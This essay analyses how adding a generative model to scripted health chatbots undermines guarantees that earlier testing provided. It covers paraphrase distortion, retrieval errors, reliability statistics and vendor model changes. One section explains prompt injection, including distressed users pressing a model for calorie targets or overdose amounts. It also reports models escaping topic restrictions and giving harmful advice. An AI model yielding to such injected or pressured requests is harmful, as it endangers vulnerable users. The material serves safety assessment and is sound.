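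The researchers picked half of the radiology sentences because they contained words such as "suggests", so the rates for ordinary text are probably lower. The researchers also used a language model to compare the versions. Its ratings matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual rater's did, though the human raters agreed only weakly with one another.

In Belem and colleagues' tests on sentences from scientific papers, adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the level of certainty reduced the share of distorted paraphrases from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. Setting the temperature to zero increased the distortion. Using a larger model did not reliably help either. On the radiology paraphrases, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty in 29.1 percent of cases and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 in 27.4 percent.

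Other studies have found changes in other directions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a common fault was adding a hedge to a figure, such as changing "30%" to "roughly 30%". Human annotators in that study often disagreed about whether a rewrite had kept the meaning. *Magical* (2025), which proposes a method for putting medical texts into plain language, includes an example in which a competing method wrote that a sweet solution "does not reduce the pain" of a heel prick, a marked departure from the original.

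Rewording thus removes the guarantee for content properties, because the user receives a sentence that no one has read beforehand. It also weakens the selection property. The rules still select message 8 for a statement labelled DANGER, but the user receives the model's version, which might change "please ring" to "you could consider ringing" or leave out the emergency number. An operator can avoid this by exempting message 8 from rewording.

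### Answering questions the script does not cover

A scripted bot normally answers an unforeseen question with some form of "I don't know". An operator can send these questions to a model instead. The model receives the user's message and usually the conversation so far, and its answer goes to the user. Lilobot's designers called this component a bypass. It ran when a message matched no known intent, and its instructions contained no approved replies to imitate. Tessa's question-and-answer feature probably worked similarly.

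Most of the conversation remains scripted, but the model handles the messages that nobody foresaw when writing the script, so the operator is unlikely to have test cases for them. A content property such as "no message states a dose" covers every message the bot sends. If even one reply in a hundred comes from the model, that property is no longer proven for the bot as a whole.

When a user asked about missed pills, the scripted bot referred them to the pharmacist. With a generative model added, the bot answers the question itself, perhaps with "Take one now and skip the other." This advice could be right for one medicine and dangerous for another, and the user hasn't said which medicine they missed.

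General medical knowledge makes such answers plausible but does not ensure they are right for the case. *Editing with AI* (2025) describes doctors in India who corrected model-written answers to cataract patients. They found most answers accurate, but some did not fit local practice, such as fasting instructions meant for general anaesthesia when the operation needed only local anaesthesia. The doctors caught these errors before patients saw them, whereas the reminder bot would send its answer immediately.

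The pharmacy could instruct the model to answer only questions about the reminder service, but models do not follow such restrictions reliably. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests, in several languages and subject areas, whether a model set up for one purpose accepts the questions that belong to it and refuses the rest. Even the strongest models it tested fell far short of reliability, though newer ones may refuse more consistently. A looser restriction, to questions about medicines, would not block the question about missed pills, because that is a question about medicines. Tessa's diet advice was similarly close to the healthy-eating topics that the bot was supposed to discuss.

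The bypass also weakens the selection property, though less obviously. When the scripted bot failed to recognize a suicidal statement, it sent message 9 and asked for a yes or no. With the bypass, the same statement goes to the model. A capable model may well respond better than message 9, with concern and a crisis number. It may also miss the point or answer the literal question, and the operator can only find out how often by testing.

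### Answering from retrieved documents

To make the answers more dependable, the pharmacy could store the leaflets for its medicines and use a search program to find the passages that best match each question. The model then receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Operators tend to say that such a chatbot is restricted to approved sources, as Cass's founder said of Tessa.

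A model that answers from approved sources still writes new text. For example, the leaflet might tell patients to take a forgotten dose as soon as they remember it and never to take a double dose, without mentioning two forgotten doses. Asked about two, the model has to either say that the leaflet doesn't cover this or extend the rule. It could answer "take both as soon as you remember", which sounds like the leaflet but contradicts it. Even an accurate answer would breach the pharmacy's requirement, because leaflets state doses and the ten messages did not, so approving a leaflet for patients to read does not approve it as a source for this bot.

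*Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model the official leaflets reduces errors in the instructions it writes. In the study, 62 Brazilian doctors, nurses and dentists prescribed for simulated patients and judged the instructions that models wrote to accompany the prescriptions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote instructions both with and without the leaflets. GPT-4, which the paper calls ChatGPT-4.0, wrote them without the leaflets.

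| Model | Evaluations | Would lead to incorrect use | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 66 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 19 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with leaflets | 66 | 19 | 6 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. (The abstract gives 19 cases as 22.8 percent, apparently a misprint for 28.8.) The leaflets raised the small model's median quality score from 66.5 to 79.9, but this was not statistically significant either. The study had too few cases to rule out a modest benefit, but more than a quarter of the instructions written with the leaflet supplied would still have misled a patient.

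Such errors can arise in the search or in the writing. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) tested the writing alone by giving small models complete clinical notes to rephrase. A stronger model then split a sample of the rephrased notes into single statements and compared them with the originals. In this check, the original notes supported 90 percent of the statements written by a Llama model and 97 percent of those written by a Mistral model, so 3 to 10 percent were unsupported even though the models had the full notes.

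Retrieval systems usually supply short passages, which can make unsupported statements more common. When the researchers cut long notes into pieces of about 150 words, the Llama model kept far more of the original detail, but its share of unsupported statements rose from about 10 to 13 percent. Mistral's rose from 4 to 6 percent. The pieces lacked context, and the models tended to fill it in with plausible details.

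An answer can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had replaced the heart drug atenolol with metoprolol. One model's discharge instructions left out every medication change. Another model's instructions mentioned metoprolol but left out the instruction to stop atenolol, so a patient who followed them could have taken both.

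### Running the whole conversation

In the arrangement that gives the model the most freedom, the script serves only as guidance. The model receives a description of the bot's job, perhaps with the ten messages as examples, along with the whole conversation, and writes every reply. If a user asks about the missed pills, the model may ask which medicine they take, suggest how many pills to take, and suggest a different number if the user objects.

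When a user wrote STOP, one rule in the scripted bot both sent message 10 and switched off the reminder timer. If a model writes the reply instead, it can tell the user that it has stopped the reminders, but they will keep coming unless separate code has cancelled them.

Brown University's *New study* (2025) describes how this arrangement performs in counselling. Seven trained peer counsellors held sessions with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to use cognitive behavioural therapy. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed simulated chats based on real counselling conversations. The researchers identified 15 ethical risks, including indifferent replies to suicidal thoughts and failure to refer users to suitable help. The list doesn't show how often these failures occur, and later models may behave differently.

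The table applies the pharmacy's two requirements to each addition. "No guarantee" means that only samples of conversations can support the property.

| What the model does | No message states a dose | A suicidal statement always brings message 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully scripted) | Guaranteed | Guaranteed once the bot has the right label; recognition is uncertain except for listed phrases |
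| Interprets the user's message | Guaranteed | As above, but recognition is uncertain even for listed phrases |
| Chooses among approved messages | Guaranteed | No guarantee |
| Rewords an approved message | No guarantee | The rules still select message 8, but its wording may change |
| Answers questions the script does not cover | No guarantee | As in the scripted bot, except that unrecognized statements go to the model |
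| Answers from retrieved documents | No guarantee, and the documents may contain doses | As in the scripted bot, except that unrecognized statements go to the model |
| Runs the whole conversation | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The sharpest change in the table comes at rewording. Up to that point, the model can only cause the bot to send the wrong approved message. Once the model can reword messages, the bot can send any sentence, so the operator can no longer prove that it sends only approved ones, even if they regard the rewording as cosmetic.

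### Effects on the steps that stay scripted

In a mixed system, generated text can change how the scripted parts work, because it can break assumptions that their rules depend on about what the bot said last.

Suppose the reminder bot has asked at eight whether the user has taken the morning medicine, and the user replies with the missed-pills question. The model answers it and adds, "Did you miss one yesterday evening too?" The user writes "yes". The morning reminder is still open in the conversation state, so the rules treat this "yes" as the answer to message 1. The bot sends message 3, "Thank you. I have noted that.", and records the morning medicine as taken. Every rule has worked as written, and message 3 is one of the approved ten, but the person who wrote the rule assumed that a "yes" could only answer a question from the script.

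The reverse can also happen, when generated text refers to something the script has no record of. The text might promise a reminder in two hours when no rule has set a timer. Lilobot has a similar gap. Its rules track the simulated child's beliefs, such as how much it trusts the counsellor, and update those beliefs when they recognize a message. According to the published description, the rules make no such update when the reply is improvised. The child could therefore tell a trainee that it feels better while the rules still record distrust.

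Generated text also influences later generated text. In the robotics-camp program, each time the model wrote a follow-up question, it received the last ten turns, including its own earlier questions. Belem and colleagues measured one way such effects can accumulate by having models paraphrase their own paraphrases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of medical sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. A chatbot also builds on what it wrote earlier, though it does not normally rewrite one sentence five times.

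Users also adapt to the model's replies. When one child at the camp answered a scripted question about the day's work with "your hair and your lashes", the model replied that this did not seem to be about her work, although decorating the robot was part of the activity. Sharma and colleagues observed that such replies discouraged children or pushed them towards talking only about programming. This changed how the children answered later scripted questions, even though the questions were the same.

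Answers, however, tend to lead to more questions. A user who has twice read "I cannot answer questions about your medicine" will probably stop asking, but one who has received a sensible answer about missed pills may go on to ask about alcohol, pregnancy or a rash. The evidence for this effect is indirect. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, includes questions beyond the agent's task because people at work often ask them. At the robotics camp, the children's average reply grew from 2.6 to 3.6 words after a generated follow-up question, but this is weak evidence because there were only nine children and the results varied widely.

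If users begin to write longer and more varied messages, the scripted parts have to interpret those too. The rule-based Lilobot had trouble with complex sentences, and matching against a word list works no better. If a user writes "Yes, but it made me dizzy, should I skip tonight's?", the reminder bot thanks the user and records the yes.

### Instructions and user text in one stream

In the scripted bot, a user's text can influence which message the program sends, but it never becomes part of the program. A language model lacks this separation. The software joins the pharmacy's instructions, the conversation and the user's latest message into one text, which the model continues token by token. Markers may show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But this is a learned tendency, and user text that reads like an instruction can still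 change what the model does. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent it by passing the input to the database separately from the command. The database then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains. The bot's message table offers the same kind of protection.

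Telephone networks once had a similar problem because they carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, which let people operate them by whistling, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes the NCSC's author, who sees "a good chance" that there will never be a proper one. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reports his advice that organisations limit the damage a redirected model can do.

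The possible damage depends on where the operator adds the model. If the model only returns a label or a message number, a user who redirects it can get the wrong one of ten approved messages. If it writes text, the user can get text that the operator meant to exclude. If the chatbot uses retrieval, instructions that someone has inserted into a stored document can have the same effect.

In a health chatbot, the person typing may be both the attacker and the victim of a prompt injection, although the two are usually discussed as separate people. Someone with an eating disorder may badly want a calorie target, and someone in despair may want to know how many pills are too many. They need no technical skill to press a model for an answer, and may do so without meaning to attack it. The scripted bot would send them message 6, 7 or 8, or at worst fail to understand, however often they rephrased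 the request.

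## Why earlier test results do not cover the changed system

When an operator adds a generative model to a tested chatbot, the earlier test results, such as those from a message review, a reading of transcripts or a randomized trial, describe only the scripted version. How much they apply to the new version depends on the kind of result and on which replies the model now writes.

### From reading every message to sampling

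A reviewer can read all ten of the reminder bot's messages, but nobody can read every reply that a language model might write. With the vocabulary of 50,000 tokens assumed earlier, there are about 10²³⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens, or two to three sentences. Testers therefore have to estimate from a sample how often replies fail.

There are too many possible replies to read them all, but their number does not affect how well sampling works. If 3,000 sampled replies contain no failure, that result is equally strong evidence whether the system has 10,000 possible replies or 10²³⁵, because the sample measures how often failures occur, not how many bad replies exist. But sampling can only show that failures are rare, and only if the sampled conversations resemble the ones that users will have.

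The calculation applied earlier to Tessa's transcripts limits how common failures could be. If *n* independent results include no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, because for small *p* the chance that all *n* replies pass is almost exactly e⁻ᵖⁿ. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and a single failure in the sample raises the 95 percent figure from 3 to about 4.7.

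To show that a chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 replies, a tester needs 3,000 replies without a failure. For one in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000. A limit of one failure in 1,000 is demanding for a chatbot, but it is not unusual. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that the software-based part of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands.

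The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean sample at most one time in twenty. People easily misread it as the chance that the true failure rate lies below the bound. An operator who tries twenty versions of a model's instructions, all with a true failure rate exactly at the bound, should expect one to pass.

### Counting replies and counting users

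Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,207 replies from a generative version of Woebot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* and found none that broke its guardrails. The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of 3/2,207, or about one in 736 replies. But the replies went to only 81 people, about 27 each. If each person counts as one trial, the bound is 3/81, so up to 3.7 percent of users could encounter a failure during a two-week period like the study's.

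If the replies were independent, these two bounds would agree, because someone who receives 27 replies, each with a 1-in-736 chance of failure, has about a 3.7 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The bounds diverge when failures cluster among users. A person keeps the same worries and writing habits throughout, and the model usually receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so something that went wrong once is likely to go wrong again. In the extreme case, every reply to a few users fails. Up to 3.7 percent of all replies could then be failures, and the 2,207 replies would provide no more evidence than 81 independent ones.

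The Woebot replies include one such cluster. The reviewers noted four replies that broke no guardrail but were still undesirable, and three of them came from one session in which a user wrote in Spanish and the bot answered in Spanish. If the four had been distributed at random among 81 people with equal numbers of replies, the chance that three or more came from the same person would have been about one in 1,700.

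The 81 people also differed from the public because Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had a suicide plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the previous year. Neither bound therefore applies to the users for whom a failure could matter most.

### Forecasting failures that the sample did not contain

Operators usually want to know what will happen after launch, when a chatbot may send far more messages than anyone tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a forecast for an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

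If we count replies instead of hours, a clean sample of 2,207 replies gives even odds that the next 2,207 will also be clean. The chance that the next 22,000 will all be clean is about 9 percent, and for the next million it is about 0.2 percent. Without other evidence, a test supports a forecast only for roughly as many replies as it covered. Tessa's last transcript review, for example, was only about as large as the bot's traffic over one holiday weekend in May 2023.

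Fixing faults found in testing helps less and less, because the faults that often cause errors show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

All these figures assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao dropped this assumption, using a model with a second number, λ, the probability that one failure is directly followed by another. If λ equals the overall failure rate, the tests are independent, and a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests. If its failures instead come in runs of ten on average (λ = 0.9), that chance rises to 74 percent. In the extreme case of λ = 1, a system fails either every test or none, so one with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 has an almost 99.99 percent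 chance of passing any number of tests.

Testers of language models can create this problem themselves by repeating questions. If one question in 500 gets a dangerous answer half the time, the overall failure rate is one in 1,000. A tester who asks 3,000 different questions has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who asks 30 questions 100 times each also collects 3,000 replies, but has only a 6 percent chance of seeing a failure, because the 30 questions probably don't include a bad one.

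Salako and Zhao also calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor can justify if they think it unlikely, but possible, that the tests are correlated in this way. With a 5 percent doubt, confidence in the system first rises as it passes more tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. This is a worst case among all the beliefs consistent with that doubt. Confidence can fall even though no test has failed, because a very long clean record can also mean that the tests are too easy or that the check that decides between pass and fail is missing failures. A chatbot's tester could have written every question from the same few templates, or could be relying on a second model as judge that does not flag a calorie target.

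Salako and Zhao wrote about software in general. The failure rate in their model is constant over time, so the model does not describe a program that changes through updates.

### What Tessa's clean transcripts covered

The 26,305 clean lines from the scripted Tessa put an upper bound of about one in 8,800 on its rate of serious errors. Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among 25,000 from the holiday weekend in 2023, a rate almost nine times that bound.

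The two counts are not strictly comparable, since Cass probably included the bot's messages as well as the users'. Still, Chan and colleagues need not have been careless or unlucky. The scripted course they sampled contained no calorie target, so it had no chance of sending one. If they had read ten times as many lines, the bound would have been ten times tighter, but it still would not have applied to a version with a question-and-answer feature that could write new text.

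The users had also changed, from women working through a prevention course to a group that included many people testing the bot. Even an unchanged program can fail at a different rate when people use it differently.

### Replacing a system with one that is probably better

Few operators install an upgrade they expect to be worse, so an operator might reasonably argue that upgrading a system with a good record should make it even better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much weight the old record should carry for someone who believes, but is not certain, that the new version is no worse.

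Let *p* be the old system's probability of failing on a single demand, which for a chatbot could be one message that needs a reply. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new version's probability is no higher. With probability *c*, then, the new version fails at a rate of at most *p*. With probability 1 − *c* it is worse, and the old record sets no limit on how much worse, so a cautious calculation has to allow for a version that fails every time. The expected failure probability of the new version can therefore be as high as

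*cp* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 0.0101, a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt, so it would be 0.01 even if the old system never failed. The assessor would have to be 99.99 percent sure to keep the expected rate to about twice the old one.

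This calculation treats the old failure rate as known. If the assessor also doubts that rate, the two doubts are added together. A rule-of-three bound leaves a 5 percent doubt, if one reads its confidence level as a degree of belief (which is a slight stretch). Adding the 1 percent doubt about the upgrade raises the worst-case expectation to about 6 percent.

The result assumes that the two versions have the same job and environment, and that each has a fixed probability of failure. The worst case is also unrealistic for a chatbot, since somebody would notice within an hour if every reply were harmful. If a quick trial has ruled out any failure rate above 1 percent, the expected rate is at most 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002, which is only twice the old rate. However, this lower figure depends on having tested the new version.

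The trial also has to include the situations in which the new version fails. A bot could give diet advice every time someone with an eating disorder asks about losing weight and still get a perfect score in a trial where nobody asks that. Littlewood and colleagues mention a case of software used under new conditions. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

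Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might start with the same beliefs about its failure rate, then update them with tests of the new version. Suppose the assessor believed the old version's failure rate was equally likely to be 50 percent or one in 10,000, and the new version passes 100 tests. A version that fails half the time would almost certainly have failed at least one of them, so the assessor concludes that the new version's rate is one in 10,000.

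But a change that makes the system "no worse" could also have cut the bad version's failure rate from 50 percent to 1 percent. That improvement can cause tests to miss a fault they would have caught before, because a version that fails 1 percent of the time passes all 100 tests more than a third of the time. The clean result therefore doesn't rule this version out, and the expected failure rate in that case is about 28 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

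### Regression tests that still pass

Developers normally use regression tests to catch damage from an upgrade. For the reminder bot, they might have 48, one for each combination of six states and eight labels. One test sends "not yet" after the morning reminder and checks that the bot returns message 4.

Suppose the pharmacy now lets a model answer users' questions. The 42 tests that don't involve the label QUESTION run through the same rules as before and pass. The other six fail because they expect message 6 and get a newly written answer. The pharmacy wanted this change, so the developers will probably consider these tests out of date and delete or rewrite them.

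The tests are hard to rewrite because there is no longer a single correct text to compare each reply with. Acceptable and dangerous answers to the missed-pills question can each take thousands of forms. The developers can search for forbidden words, measure similarity to a reference answer, or have a person or another model judge the reply, but each method replaces an exact comparison with a judgement that may be wrong. In the study by Jones and colleagues, simplified medical guidelines got high similarity scores even though pharmacists found changes of meaning in them.

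If the model rewords all the approved messages instead, the exact comparisons fail throughout the test suite. The developers then have to loosen every test, including those for messages that used to be fixed, to make the suite pass again.

A passing suite doesn't support a rule-of-three bound on the failure rate either, however many tests it contains. The rule requires a random sample of what users write, but developers choose their tests, usually one for each situation they have thought of. A model that answers unforeseen questions works mainly in situations those tests leave out.

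Testing the new component separately can also mislead. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new component may be more reliable than the old one when judged by its own specification, yet make the whole system less reliable if that specification misdescribes what the system needs. In Tessa's case, a test of whether the question feature gave accurate, conventional health information might well have passed its advice on calorie deficits, and would have failed the scripted bot for saying it had no answer, which was much safer.

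### Average benefit and rare harm

A randomized trial compares averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot improves a symptom score by 0.2 standard deviations on average, about as much as Tessa improved concerns about weight and shape. If it also made one user in 200 worse by two standard deviations, the average benefit would fall from 0.20 to 0.19. In a trial with 350 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the average result would not reveal the harm.

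Tessa's trial had 352 people in the chatbot group. If a harm affects one user in 200, there is a 17 percent chance that a group of that size includes no affected users. If it included one or two, the researchers would have trouble telling whether the chatbot had caused the harm, because some people on the waiting list also got worse without it. Reading the affected users' conversations could help, but the trial's comparison of averages does not require it.

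If the generative model writes only one reply in a hundred, most users still go through nearly the same course, and its average benefit is probably similar, though nobody has tested this for Tessa. But a small number of new replies can cause most of the rare harm while barely affecting the average. The operator could therefore be wrong to infer from the earlier trial that the course is still safe, even if it still works.

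### How much similarity can count

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, accepts experience from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict, since small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do. A long record of good operation is still relevant after a small change, but less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

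Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and they note that programs, unlike many mechanical parts, can behave very differently after a small change. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had assigned a number to the confidence *c*. They suggest that records of past repairs could provide one, because fixing a fault improves a program more often than it damages it. That would justify a value above 0.5, which is far below 0.99.

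Calculations by Littlewood and colleagues show how much the new system's similarity to the old one should count, once someone has chosen a number for that similarity. The table below assumes the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. It gives the new version's expected failures per 10,000 demands after different numbers of tests without a failure. The two middle columns follow their worst-case formulas. The last column is for an assessor who ignores the old system and initially considers every failure rate equally likely.

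| Clean tests of the new version | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse | Old record ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,109 | 210 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 51 | 17 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The comparison is rough, because the middle columns are worst cases and the last one isn't. But it suggests that the old record helps less as tests of the new version accumulate, making a large difference after ten tests and almost none after a thousand. The middle columns never fall below 10, because a cautious assessor who knows only that the new version is "no worse" can't assume it is better.

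Salako and colleagues reached a similarly mixed result for self-driving cars. In their example, a car with no predecessor needs about 75 million miles without a fatality to support 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is below one per 100 million miles. This assumes that the assessor is already 90 percent sure the car meets a much stricter design goal. Depending on the form of the assessor's prior beliefs, a good record from an earlier version or another city could reduce the required mileage considerably, leave it unchanged or even increase it. The increases came from odd worst cases, such as the belief that an excellent old version makes a slightly inadequate new one likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject such beliefs, but point out that the evidence in their examples did not exclude them.

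Some changes, because of how they work, justify high confidence that the new system is at least as safe as the old one. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can only shut a system down. Apart from unlikely design mistakes, the new system can then fail only where the old one would also have failed. A generative layer usually keeps the old replies and adds new ones, so the new system can fail where the old one would not have.

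The contrast is even starker for a content property, such as never stating a dose. The scripted reminder bot cannot state a dose (*p* = 0), so a new version is "no worse" only if it cannot state one either. Once a model writes some of the replies, no assessor can be confident of that, so *c* is close to 0. The formula then gives an expected failure rate close to 1, because the old guarantee provides no information about the generated replies.

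Similarity to the tested system can be stronger evidence if the operator compares the two systems part by part. When the reminder bot sends one of the ten stored messages, the proof that no message states a dose still covers that reply. Only the generated replies need new evidence. If they make up one reply in a hundred and a tester reads 300 of them without finding a dose, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on their failure rate, and therefore 0.01 percent on the rate for all replies. Without the old proof, the tester would have to read 30,000 replies drawn from the whole system to support the same bound.

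This saving requires the program to record which replies the model wrote, and the 300 must be replies to real users' questions. The share of generated replies also has to stay near 1 percent. If users start asking more questions because they now get answers, and the share rises to 10 percent, the same 300 clean replies support a bound of only one in 1,000. For selection properties, scripted and generated replies can't be separated as cleanly, because a generated question can change what a user's next "yes" means, so the old results for the scripted replies no longer fully apply.

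## How a vendor's update changes a product its operator has not touched

The calculations above apply only when the operator knows that the system has changed. Many operators rent their language model, often through another company, and any of these suppliers can change the chatbot's behaviour while the operator's script and settings stay the same.

### The companies between the model and the user

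Suppose the pharmacy rents its reminder bot from a chatbot platform and offers it under its own name. The platform's software adds instructions to each user's question, sends it to a language model and passes on the answer. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trained the model, and either that developer or a cloud company such as Microsoft runs it.

| Link | Woebot trial | Tessa | What it can change without the operator acting |
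|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | Not published | Which model a name refers to; how long a model remains available |
| Hosting service | Microsoft Azure | Not published | The serving software; the content filter; the replacement for a retired model |
| Chatbot platform | Woebot Health | Cass | The hidden instructions; the choice of model; features for all customers |
| Operator | Woebot Health | NEDA | (Controls its own script and settings) |

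Woebot Health filled two of these roles, so its own staff wrote the model's instructions. NEDA depended on Cass for everything behind the script, and Cass's 2022 upgrade changed the platform.

Content filters are easy to overlook because they rarely do anything visible. Campellone and colleagues report that in the Woebot trial, Microsoft's filter ran both the text sent to the model and the model's reply through several classifiers for hate, sexual violence, self-harm and other content. If a host made such a filter stricter, a user's suicidal statement that used to get an answer could produce an error instead. The user would then see whatever the platform had been programmed to show for errors.

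Vendors also replace the classifiers that platforms use for their own checks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists its text-moderation classifiers as shut down in October 2025 and recommends a newer one, omni-moderation. A platform that blocked every reply scoring above, say, 0.4 on the old classifier would need to choose a new threshold, because the new classifier may score the same text differently.

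### What a model's name refers to

To get an answer, the platform's software sends the host a model name, the instructions and the conversation. The host runs the model that the name refers to. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed and usually dated version such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Others are aliases, which the vendor can point to a newer version at any time.

Suppose the platform used OpenAI's alias chat-latest and finished testing the reminder bot on 23 June 2026. The next day OpenAI pointed the alias to a newer model. The platform's software kept sending the same requests, but a different model now answered them.

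OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved aliases to different models four times between February and August 2026. The three aliases involved follow the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use and warns that it will keep updating the ChatGPT model. Google Cloud also offers aliases that always point to its latest stable model.

An operator may learn little about an update from the vendor's announcement. When OpenAI updated gpt-5.2-chat-latest on 10 February, it told developers in the changelog only that the name now pointed to the latest model in ChatGPT. In its release notes for ChatGPT users, OpenAI described the update as more measured in tone and better at answering people who wanted advice. Those changes would benefit most products but might not benefit a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, such as Tessa.

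According to a copy of OpenAI's technical reference hosted by Apidog, the same instructions may work differently after a move from one dated version of GPT-4o to the next, and OpenAI considers this a backwards-compatible change. The term makes sense to a software engineer because old requests still work and replies still arrive in the expected format. But a reply in the expected format can still contain unsafe advice, such as telling a user to take two pills.

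The same reference recommends pinning, which means requesting a particular snapshot so that a moved alias has no effect. Newer names such as gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-4-6 have no date in them, so an operator has to look up whether they refer to fixed snapshots. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer confused by an email about coming shutdowns complained that it listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it.

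### Why pinning only delays the change

A pinned snapshot lasts only until the host retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It may also move faster where safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of its best-known models, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its list.

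Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a shorter minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and the company has recently given little more than that. On 30 September 2026, it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It withdrew the model on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name.

Microsoft sets a model's retirement date when the model becomes generally available, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. It sends a reminder at least 60 days before retirement. Setting the date early helps operators plan but helps less with testing, because Microsoft chooses the official replacement only about 90 to 120 days before the old model retires. Tessa's randomized trial followed its participants for six months, so an operator could not run a trial that long on the official replacement before having to switch.

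Vendors handle a model's retirement date differently. At Anthropic, requests to the old model fail, so somebody will notice that the chatbot has stopped answering. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose among three settings: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version retires, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working. With either of the first two settings, the chatbot keeps running on a different model.

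On 31 March 2026, Microsoft switched one type of deployment from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. It had not offered GPT-5.1 on that type before, so customers who wanted to test the model first had to use another type. OpenAI has made similar substitutions. In July 2023 it announced that programs using the names ada, babbage, curie and davinci would switch automatically to newer models the following January, while programs using text-davinci-003 would need a manual change.

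Vendors send warnings about model changes to the account holder. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using the model, and Microsoft emails the owners of the subscription. Anthropic emails customers of its own service and tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. If the pharmacy rents its bot from a platform, any such emails go to the platform. The pharmacy will hear of the change only if the platform tells it, and the platform may have no duty to do so unless the contract requires it.

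Retirement dates also differ between hosts. A Microsoft schedule lists 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 on Azure, three months before OpenAI's date for the same snapshot. An operator who uses Azure but checks OpenAI's website could therefore plan for the wrong day.

Moving to the replacement model may require more than changing the model's name in the code, because the settings used in the old tests may no longer exist. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and in October 2026 the company removed the setting from the latest version of its interface. A platform that tested its chatbot at temperature zero therefore cannot run the replacement at that setting. Defaults can also change. GPT-5.5 came with a new default for how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which affects any program that does not set the amount itself.

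### The model in the Woebot trial

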